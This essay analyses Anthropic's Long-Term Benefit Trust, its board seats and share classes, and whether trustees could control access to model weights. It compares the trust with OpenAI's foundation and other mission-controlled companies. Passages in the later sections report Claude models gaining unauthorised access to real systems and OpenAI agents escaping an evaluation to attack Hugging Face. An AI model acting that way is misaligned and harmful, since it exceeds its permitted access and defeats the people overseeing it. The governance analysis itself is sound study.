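Companies once used staggered boards mainly to discourage hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would already struggle to gain control while the Trust could elect most of the board, so a staggered board would mainly protect the other three directors. It could also extend the founders' influence. If Founder LLC elected a director shortly before its share ended, and the transition put that director in the last group to face election, the director could stay for about three more years.

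### The employees' Class E share

The employees' Class E stock votes "only on certain limited matters", as Anthropic describes it, and is not among the classes that elect directors.

In September, before Anthropic filed publicly, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Those issues may include the Trust. If thezvi is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, the founders cannot do so without the employees' votes.

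Class E votes depend mostly on how many shares an employee pledges to charity, so an early employee with a large holding can get far more of them than someone who joined last year. Long-serving staff who have worked closely with the founders therefore probably hold a disproportionate share of the votes. These people may also know the mission best and be the hardest to mislead about a model. It is hard to predict whether they would side with the trustees in a dispute, though at OpenAI staff sided with their chief executive.

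A founder who needed employees' votes to weaken the Trust would find it almost impossible to keep the plan secret. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, so the founder would have to explain the reason to many people, some of whom would talk to journalists. This helps protect against insider capture, which usually depends on few people knowing, but it helps little if the founders can openly persuade staff that the trustees are being unreasonable.

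Class E stock expires when the Class F share does. Any power to overrule the trustees that depends on both classes would then presumably end too, unless the charter passes it to someone else.

### The seventh board seat

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. La Nación reports that it chooses three directly but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to choose or remove the fourth. The founders will probably control that committee, according to the newspaper.

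On this description, the trustees can be sure of choosing only three directors. General stockholders elect another three, and since the Class F share carries more than half of that vote, the founders choose them. Two of the three are the Amodeis. Before the listing, preferred stockholders elected the third, which gave investors a director the founders had not chosen, but the founders have since gained control of that seat too. The seventh director could therefore break a tie between these two groups of three, and neither the trustees nor the founders can fill that seat alone.

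Daniela Amodei can sit on the committee because of Nasdaq's exemption for a "controlled company", in which a single person, group or company has more than half the votes for electing directors. The exemption makes sense for a company whose main owner could choose the board anyway. KSL reports that the Trust is Anthropic's controlling party, so the Trust's voting power allowed a founder to join the committee that limits that power. The exemption is optional, so Anthropic could have put only independent directors on the committee.

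There is a reasonable case for requiring the trustees and the founders to agree on the seventh director. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator and the two sides then agree on a neutral third. A director acceptable to both sides might similarly have everyone's trust in a crisis. The requirement would also prevent three trustees, the majority of a full Trust, from taking control of one of the world's most valuable companies against the wishes of everyone who runs it.

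The comparison with arbitration does not hold when the sides cannot agree on a candidate. Arbitration rules usually let a court or another institution make the appointment, so neither party gains by refusing every candidate. Anthropic's seventh seat has no known fallback of this kind. If the founders benefit more from an empty seat than from an independent-minded director, they can keep withholding consent.

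The trustees might try to change the committee instead. A board usually appoints its committee members by majority vote, so four sympathetic directors could replace Daniela Amodei unless the charter protects her place. But the trustees would need the seventh director's vote to do that, and they cannot get a seventh director without the committee, so the first appointment is the most important.

It is unclear when the consent requirement began. If Anthropic added it at the listing, the trustees probably had to agree, because the change reduced the rights of their class of stock. They would have given up an independent majority only months after gaining it, though they may have got something in return.

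### When the board splits three to three

If the Trust's three directors in office occupy the seats that need no consent, the vacant seat is the seventh, and the board can split evenly. It is unconfirmed whether the chief executive can still break ties, as he could under the October charter. La Nación calls the seventh director's vote "potentially tie-breaking", but that doesn't establish what happens while the seat is empty.

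The wording of the motion matters almost as much as the tie-break, because a motion normally fails if the vote is tied. If the Trust's three directors want to stop a transfer of model weights and the other three support it, a motion to approve the transfer would normally fail, and so would a motion to block it.

| Situation | Motion to stop the transfer | Motion to approve the transfer |
|---|---|---|
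| Seventh director sides with the Trust's three | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
| Seventh director sides with the other three | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, 4–3 |
| Seat empty, no tie-break | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–3 |
| Seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | Fails | Passes |

With no tie-break, an even split on the board leaves the existing rule in place. The Trust's three directors can therefore block a transfer if company policy requires the board to approve it, but not if the chief executive already has authority to make it. A standing rule that nobody may copy the weights of the most capable models without board approval would give these directors much more power than an emergency vote would. They would need a majority to adopt the rule, which would be easier to win before a dispute than during one.

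If the tie-breaking rule survived, the chief executive would win either way unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have one in the clearest cases of insider capture, such as if he wanted to give the weights to a company he privately owned. If he then abstained, the Trust's directors would win by three votes to two. But a chief executive who sincerely believed that only he could be trusted with a powerful model might have no financial conflict, and he would probably see his motives as a reason to vote.

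A director whom both sides have to approve would not necessarily be neutral either. TheWrap observed that directors will not easily forget who nominated them. A seventh director would owe the seat both to the trustees who made the nomination and to the committee that consented to it. The trustees would also have less influence over this director than over the other three, because they could not remove the director on their own.

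### A founder or chief executive who wants the weights

The seven founders have voted as equals inside Founder LLC only since the listing, but they have worked together for much longer. All of them came from OpenAI, and according to The Straits Times, they remain united five years after founding Anthropic. How well the structure protects the weights depends largely on whether the other founders would support a chief executive who misused the weights.

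Two groups could independently stop a chief executive acting alone. The Trust's three directors would need only one more vote to dismiss him, and a director elected by the founders might well supply it if the founders also opposed him. Four of his six co-founders could also direct the Class F share's vote to remove him from the board, as long as the charter lets stockholders remove him without cause. If his colleagues oppose him, the main uncertainty is whether they would learn of his plan in time.

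A united group of founders would be much harder to stop. They choose three directors, can probably prevent the appointment of a seventh, and may be able to overrule the trustees if the employees agree. The Trust's directors could ask questions, refuse to approve anything that needed their votes, and resign in protest. A listed company must normally report a director's resignation within four business days. According to La Nación, the law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks the incentive to be open could be as powerful as Anthropic's other mechanisms. But someone could copy the model weights in half an hour, and publicity afterwards would not recover them.

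The founders might not need the board's permission to get access to the model weights. Several of them run parts of the company, and Tom Brown is its chief compute officer. One vote in Founder LLC gives a founder no access to the weights, but a senior technical job may come with access to the machines that hold them, or with authority over the people who guard them. The Trust's right to elect directors does not remove that access or authority.

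A key share could add most to the Trust's existing powers here. The trustees could refuse a request themselves, without needing a seventh director or the consent of Daniela Amodei's committee. To get past a refusal, the founders would have to persuade a majority of the trustees, wait for their terms to end and hope for more agreeable successors, or seek to overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Each would take longer than giving an order to an engineer, and the last would be very hard to keep secret.

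That advantage depends on who appoints the person holding the share. If Anthropic's board appointed the holder, a three-to-three split could leave the position empty, or the chief executive could fill it with a casting vote. If the nominating committee had to consent, the founders could reject anyone likely to refuse them. To preserve the advantage, the trustees would have to hold the share themselves or appoint its holder without the company's approval, and the holder would need the same protection from a tempting job offer as the trustees.

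## How the Trust has used its powers since 2023

The trustees' past conduct is better evidence of how they would handle a key share than the documents that set out their powers. They have been in office for about three years, but most of their work is private, and the public has mainly seen them appoint directors.

### Four appointments and a vacancy

| Seat | When the Trust gained the right to fill it | Who filled it | Delay |
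|---|---|---|---|
| First | Series C round, May 2023 | Jay Kreps, around May 2024 | About a year |
| Second | Unconfirmed, but by May 2025 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | Unknown |
| Third | Unconfirmed, but by February 2026 | Chris Liddell, probably between late January and May 2026 | Unknown |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, by May 2026 | Less than four months |
| First again | May 2026, when Kreps resigned | Nobody by 7 October 2026 | More than four months |

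Several of these dates are inferences. Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, wrote of "two exciting years" in the farewell post that loops links to, which puts his appointment around May 2024. Someone else may have held the first seat before him, so it was not necessarily empty during the year's delay. Hastings's appointment is easier to date, because Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported it on 29 May 2025.

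The Trust's appointment of Liddell is the least certain. According to loops, Anthropic did not say who had chosen him, and the Trust can be identified only by a process of elimination. When Anthropic announced changes among the trustees on 21 January 2026, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, named Kreps and Hastings as examples of directors the Trust had appointed but did not mention Liddell, who therefore probably joined later. Narasimhan joined while Kreps was still a director, so the Trust's directors outnumbered the others for less than four months. If Kreps's seat was still empty when trading began on 19 November, it had been vacant for about six months.

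These dates could mean that the trustees choose carefully. Hastings had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which is fairly similar to deciding whether an AI model is safe to release. People like this are busy and often have conflicts of interest, and loops presumes that is why Kreps left. The trustees also filled the fourth seat quickly once they had the right to. They may have left Kreps's seat empty because the company was about to change the rules for the board.

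The other reading is that the trustees are passive. They took about a year to appoint their first director and another year to appoint their second. They may also have been slow to use their right to a third. By TIME's figures, Anthropic had raised enough by 2024 to pass the charter's $6 billion milestone. If that milestone governed the third seat and the board acted promptly, the trustees could have filled the seat well before 2026.

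The last delay is the hardest to defend because Kreps's seat was empty while Anthropic was preparing the founders' Class F share, when a fourth director would have been especially useful to the Trust. The trustees had run several searches by then and could have kept a reserve candidate in mind. But if filling that seat already required the nominating committee's consent, the founders may have caused some of the delay.

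The Trust was short of trustees throughout this period. It had only three when it appointed Kreps and Hastings, and probably three when it appointed Liddell and Narasimhan. If the trustees decided by majority, two people could choose a director of one of the world's most valuable companies.

### What trustees have said about their work

The most specific account of the trustees' routine comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The person said that the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, and that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares.

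If this is right, the trustees are closer to the company's decisions than their right to elect directors suggests. They can hear the arguments before a vote and question executives directly. But at board meetings they mostly hear what management has prepared for the directors, and attending gives them little way to check it independently. The pay is also large enough to matter to some trustees, who have to renew their terms every year.

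The trustees' own statements are more general. In Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment, Shah said the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its public benefit mission. He did not mention examining particular models or decisions. In Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Bernanke said that how AI turns out will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". Stubbs told Kahn that he uses AI tools in his research every day and, as a grandfather, wants to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term.

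It is unconfirmed how often the trustees meet, which documents they receive, and whether they ever meet without executives. Most of their known statements accompanied an appointment or a departure, when people usually praise one another.

When Zachary Robinson left the Trust in January 2026, he said in Anthropic's announcement that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety and public benefit had endured. The following month, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Robinson may have known of the plan and not regarded it as a retreat, or the company may not have told him about it, although he was still a trustee a few weeks before the change. He may also have praised the company out of politeness.

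### Four tests in 2026

Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Four events in 2026 fit that description.

The first was the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The company had consulted the trustees about changes under an earlier version of the policy, so they probably saw a draft, but their advice is unpublished. The trustees may have won their new rights over external reviews in exchange for accepting the change, or the company may have offered those rights to make the change easier to defend.

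The trustees may have thought the promise unwise, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The company's critics disagree. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement, "MisAnthropic", accusing Anthropic of stepping back from its commitments. Mint lists the economist Oliver Hart, who helped coin the term "amoral drift", among the statement's supporters. It is unconfirmed whether the trustees replied.

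The second test was a dispute with the US Defense Department over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The trustees were well placed to advise on the dispute. When Richard Fontaine joined the Trust, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that Fontaine's national security experience would help guide the company, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had worked for three presidential administrations. It is unconfirmed what either of them did during the dispute.

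This dispute is a poor test of the trustees' independence, even if they were closely involved, because Anthropic's managers had already chosen the expensive option and the trustees did not have to push them towards it. A better test would be a case in which the trustees disagreed with managers who wanted to give way.

The third test concerned the models' own behaviour. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says Anthropic also sent Congress a letter saying the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration. The company later retreated from that letter.

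It is unconfirmed whether the trustees asked for METR's review, whether they saw the letter before Anthropic sent it, and when they learned of the incidents. The last point matters most for custody, because a keyholder who learns of a problem only when the public does cannot prevent it. Cuéllar left the Trust in August to work for Anthropic, while the company was still analysing the incidents.

The last test was the founders' Class F share, which affected the trustees' own position. On 18 August, Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes but planned to keep the Trust's power to elect most of the board. The trustees' response has not been published, but we can infer something about what the Trust's directors did from the board's rules.

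In Delaware, a board normally has to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. With Kreps's seat empty, the Trust's three directors could have blocked the motion with a three-to-three tie, unless the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke it. Under the charter in force in early October, which Anthropic had last amended in September, he could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest. He probably had a conflict, because the change would give him a vote in Founder LLC, although he might have argued that a share with no financial value did not create one. At least one of the Trust's directors therefore probably supported the change or abstained. The same would be true if the Trust had already filled its fourth seat, because its four directors could have outvoted the other three.

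The Trust's directors had respectable reasons to support the Class F share. It protects the company from outside investors, whose pressure on the mission also worries the trustees. But it lets the founders fill the other three board seats, and the listing also made the Trust's choice for its fourth seat subject to a committee's consent. The directors may have had smaller personal interests too. Hastings has stock, and Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million purchase, connected with Liddell, in the offering.

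### Agreement, private influence or weakness

There is no known public dispute between the trustees and Anthropic's leaders. The two groups may agree, they may settle their differences privately, or the trustees may be too weak to object. The reason could also vary from one decision to another.

It is plausible that the trustees agree with Anthropic, because the company has made some choices that a mission-minded trustee would welcome. In reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei listed its support for SB 53 (a California AI safety law), its strict filtering of biological information, its delay of the Mythos model and its dispute with the Defense Department. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Kanika Bahl, who left the Trust with Robinson, also praised the company's seriousness about safety in Anthropic's January announcement, though she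 could have said nothing about it.

The Trust may plausibly have had influence in private, because boards usually settle disagreements that way. Executives who know that the trustees can replace directors may change a proposal before a vote. Trustees who want executives to speak frankly also have a reason not to claim credit in public. There is little direct evidence of such influence, because an adviser can attend every meeting without changing any decision.

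In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trustees may also have held back from using their powers because stockholders can override them. Fortune (2026) describes this override as the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. In comments reported by La Nación, Gadinis says that trustees who disagree with their directors have to make the effort to remove them, and may not be able to remove a majority.

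The lack of conflict does little to separate these explanations, because it is likely under all three. Suppose someone starts by thinking them equally likely, and that three years without conflict would have a 90% chance under agreement, 90% under weakness, and 80% under private influence. After three such years, agreement and weakness would each rise from 33% to about 35%, and private influence would fall to about 31%.

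Documents could change these figures much more. Board papers showing that Anthropic dropped an important plan after the trustees objected might have a 40% chance of existing under private influence and a 5% chance under each of the other explanations. Finding such papers would then raise the probability of private influence from 31% to about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one well-documented disagreement would be more informative than several more years without one.

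Four kinds of record would help most:

| Record | Agreement | Private influence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts before and after the trustees' advice | Few changes, because they had few objections | Changes that match their objections | Few changes despite their objections |
| Requests for information | Prompt and full answers | Prompt and full answers | Refusals and delays, or few requests |
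| The search for Kreps's successor | Trustees and founders like the same candidates | Trustees win support for a candidate the founders doubted | The committee rejects candidates, or trustees propose only safe ones |
| Trustees' private reasons for leaving | Other work, and satisfaction with the company | Other work, and examples of decisions they changed | Frustration, or a hope of working for the company |

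Anthropic could publish part of this without revealing business secrets. An annual count of the trustees' meetings, information requests and refusals would show whether they were active, but not whether they were effective. An auditor could compare the drafts and publish only a conclusion.

If a director of a listed American company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, the company normally has to describe the disagreement in a public filing. This rule will apply to Anthropic once it is listed, but Kreps left too early to be covered. The trustees are not directors, so one could resign in protest without the company having to explain why.

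### Answering within hours

A keyholder may have to decide the same night whether engineers can unlock a model to repair it. The trustees' known decisions have taken months, but they would not necessarily be slow with a key, since answering yes or no to a request is simpler than searching for a director. There is no known example of them deciding anything within hours.

The number of trustees in office affects how quickly they could answer. Suppose each trustee has a 70% chance of being available within four hours, independently of the others, and that a majority of those in office must take part. The chance of reaching enough of them is:

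- with three trustees, two of whom must take part: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 78%
- with four trustees, three of whom must take part: 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 65%
- with five trustees, three of whom must take part: about 84%

The Trust had four trustees when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so filling the last position would make it easier to reach a majority in time. The real chances of reaching one could be lower, because a public holiday or long flights to the same conference would make several trustees unavailable at once. Those who answered would still have to understand the request and agree.

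At present, Anthropic carries on as before if the trustees leave a seat empty or do not reply to a proposal. If unlocking a model required their key share, work on it would stop until they responded. If they were as slow to provide it as they have been to fill Kreps's seat, they would soon obstruct routine repairs, and engineers would have good reason to ask for standing permission. If the trustees gave that permission, the company could unlock the model without asking them, even when they would have refused.

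## What other mission trusts and foundations have done

Anthropic's trustees have had no known open dispute with the company, so evidence of how a mission trust behaves in one has to come from other organizations. OpenAI's nonprofit has faced several tests since 2023. Trusts, foundations or similar bodies also control four older companies, which make medicines, chocolate, outdoor clothing and engineering products. None of these bodies is known to have held a cryptographic key, but some have had to decide whether to resist managers, staff or investors.

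| Body | Legal form | Power over the company | Who chooses its members | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | American charity (nonprofit corporation) | Appoints every director | Its own directors | Its own directors, or a court if an attorney general sues |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Danish commercial foundation | About 77% of votes | Mostly its own board; employees elect some members | The Danish Business Authority, for serious failings |
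| Hershey Trust | Pennsylvania charitable trust | About 77% of votes in 2002 | Directors of the trustee company | A court, usually at the attorney general's request |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | Purpose trust | All votes | The Chouinard family | The Chouinard family |
| Bosch's Industrietreuhand | German limited partnership | About 93% of votes | Its existing partners | Unconfirmed |

### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

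OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on that board. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove directors. On paper, the board was in a stronger position than the Trust because it could dismiss the chief executive itself.

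In November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2023) reports that Brockman did not know the meeting was happening. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. When the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to rehire both men, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

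The directors did not publicly detail their complaint. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. TIME later reported that the board had expected pressure from investors and the press but misjudged the staff, partly because senior leaders had brought it their own concerns about Altman. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

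The four directors gave way without anyone using a legal power to overrule them. They did so because they could not run the company without its staff, and they had no successor the staff would accept and no explanation that might have won some employees over.

A key share might not have helped them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of OpenAI's conversion, notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work. Microsoft could therefore use the models that existed in 2023. If it already had working copies, locking OpenAI's copies would have done little to stop the staff from continuing their work at Microsoft.

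### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

The nonprofit nearly lost control of OpenAI again a year later, this time through an agreed plan. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that, according to The Conversation, would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business. In December the board, which could have refused, announced a plan to convert. The nonprofit would have become a charity for health, education and science, with no more control over the company than any other minority stockholder.

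The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the plans for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to him that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision to deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general. Public criticism may also have contributed, but only the attorneys general, not the civic leaders or critics, could have gone to court for the public.

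The restructuring of October 2025 created two bodies, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation and a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation controls the company through a special share, Class N. (Anthropic's Class N stock is almost the opposite, since it normally carries no votes.) The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which Bonta agreed not to object, and Delaware News (2025) lists similar ones that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, secured. The main conditions are as follows:

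- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, create most new stock that can vote for directors, or weaken the Class N share.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
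- The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of its own rights.

The agreement can end only with the written consent of both sides, and disputes about it go to a San Francisco court. The public therefore has a representative who can enforce a contract, whereas no one has such a contract in Anthropic's case.

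The condition on resources comes closest to custody of weights. Anthropic's trustees can request reasonable resources, but the company may refuse in some circumstances. OpenAI's Foundation makes the final decision about the resources it receives, so it could argue that it needs a key share to carry out its mission, though it is not known to have done so. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers services and access rather than control, and that the clause requires any access to research and intellectual property to preserve their value.

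The Foundation's power over the board is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of the company's stockholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the stock when the restructuring closed. If that stake votes against a removal, the other stockholders need

0.667 / 0.74 ≈ 90%

of their own votes. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board through Class N. It would also make its directors easier to remove, because two-thirds of the remaining stockholders would then be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so stockholders could punish a director but not install their own.

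Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive is probably harder now than it was in 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer found that a dismissal now needs the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. If the company has nine directors and Altman is the only employee among them, six of the other eight must agree. The Foundation could replace directors first to get the votes, but that would take longer and warn Altman.

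It is unconfirmed whether all these rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

### The OpenAI Foundation's record in 2026

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

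This sworn testimony is the best available evidence that a mission body can hold back an AI company's product. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company accepted the delays without complaint, so they may have done little harm to its business. Still, there is no record of Anthropic's trustees doing anything comparable, and the committee's work is close to a keyholder's, since it decides yes or no on a particular model.

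The committee's other test went less well. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain's account shows several earlier points at which someone could have stopped them:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
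- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it probably had the authority to intervene but lacked the information. A keyholder would have had the same problem. The keyholder would probably have approved the first request, because testing a model for dangerous skills is a good reason to unlock it. To refuse the next one, the keyholder would have needed to hear about the warning signs.

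The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired staff to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

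The two boards also overlap almost completely. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains this as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, to its board but not the company's. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only the Foundation. The other nine supervise decisions they share responsibility for as directors of the company. The same critics list business ties that could affect some directors' judgment. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold stock.

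California kept pressing OpenAI and sued it in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit's legal basis is unconfirmed and could be the 2025 agreement, charity law or something else. The state filed it about four months after the attack, which suggests that an attorney general can penalise a pattern of carelessness afterwards but cannot stand in for a keyholder when a request arrives.

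### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and has used all its votes. It holds about 28% of the company's capital but about 77% of the votes, through a holding company that owns all the high-voting A shares. The Foundation's statutes forbid it to sell those shares.

In 2025 the company lost ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price fell steeply. The board replaced the chief executive and proposed to bring in a few new directors gradually, but the Foundation wanted a larger change to the board at once. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave because they could not reach an agreement with the Foundation. Shareholders elected their replacements on 14 November. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former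 chief executive of Novo Nordisk who also chaired the Foundation.

The Foundation took 24 days from the announcement to the vote, in a dispute that probably began some weeks earlier. It needed weeks rather than hours even though it had the votes to fill every seat that shareholders elect, had candidates ready, and knew the business well. By comparison, one of the Anthropic Trust's four board seats was empty for more than four months in 2026.

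The dispute was mainly about commercial performance, so it is weak evidence that a foundation will sacrifice profit for a public purpose. The Foundation also lost some of its independence in winning. Sørensen chairs both bodies, so the Foundation will find it harder to judge the company's next mistake from outside.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine set up a charitable trust in 1909 to run a school for orphaned boys, and he later gave it most of his fortune. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the Hershey Company's stock and held about 77% of the votes, so nobody could take over the company without the trustees' agreement.

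In July 2002 the public learned that the trustees themselves were looking for a buyer. They had a sensible reason, because more than half of the school's money was in one company's stock. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. But residents of Hershey, the Pennsylvania town that Milton Hershey had built around his factory, feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale.

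In September the court issued a preliminary injunction. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Pennsylvania then changed its law to give the attorney general and the courts more say over any future sale of control.

Fisher may not have protected the trust's purpose. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for market movements, the stock gained over 25% when the plan became public and lost nearly 12% when the trustees dropped it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust, and so by the school. The estimate leaves out what the town would have lost if a buyer had closed the factory, but the trust's purpose was to support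 the school, not the town.

An outside enforcer can therefore stop trustees but may not serve the people the trust is meant to benefit. If a trust held a key share, the attorney general with power over it would answer to the voters of one state. Those voters might want the weights unlocked if they worked for the AI company or relied on its models.

### Patagonia and Bosch separate votes from profits

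In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave the company away in two parts. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which was 2% of the total. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its money protecting nature. Patagonia expected to pay the Collective about $100 million a year in profits the company did not reinvest.

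The Purpose Trust resembles Anthropic's Trust in that it controls directors without taking a share of the profits. But it elects the whole board, and no investor or founder holds competing votes. The Chouinard family remains in charge because they choose and oversee the people who lead the trust. The arrangement therefore preserves a founder's wishes well but does little to restrain the founder. There has been no known conflict between the trust and the company, as one would expect while the same family guides both.

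Bosch, the German engineering group, has separated votes from profits since the 1960s. A charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the capital and has no votes. A partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand has about 93% of the votes and almost no financial stake. The founder's family holds most of the rest. The partnership's members include current and former Bosch managers as well as people from other companies, and they choose their own successors.

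Bosch is an unlisted GmbH, a legal form that generally lets the owners give binding instructions to the managing directors. A body like the Industrietreuhand could therefore order such a company to lock a model, whereas Anthropic's trustees could only replace directors and wait for the new ones to act.

Former managers would also understand a technical request better than most outsiders. But they would often be judging people they had trained or promoted, which is a serious weakness in guarding against insider capture. No open clash between the partnership and Bosch's management is known. Bosch has still faced hard commercial choices under this design, and it announced about 13,000 further job cuts in September 2025.

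### Research on foundation-owned companies

Individual cases can mislead, but Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to compare them with other companies. Foundations control some of the country's largest businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues have done much of the research.

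In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners less often, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite a finding from this line of research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) had earlier compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse financially.

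These findings count against the common worry that a company without profit-seeking owners will become lazy. They are weaker evidence about the owners' courage, because an owner who rarely replaces managers may be patient or may not be paying attention, and the data do not distinguish the two.

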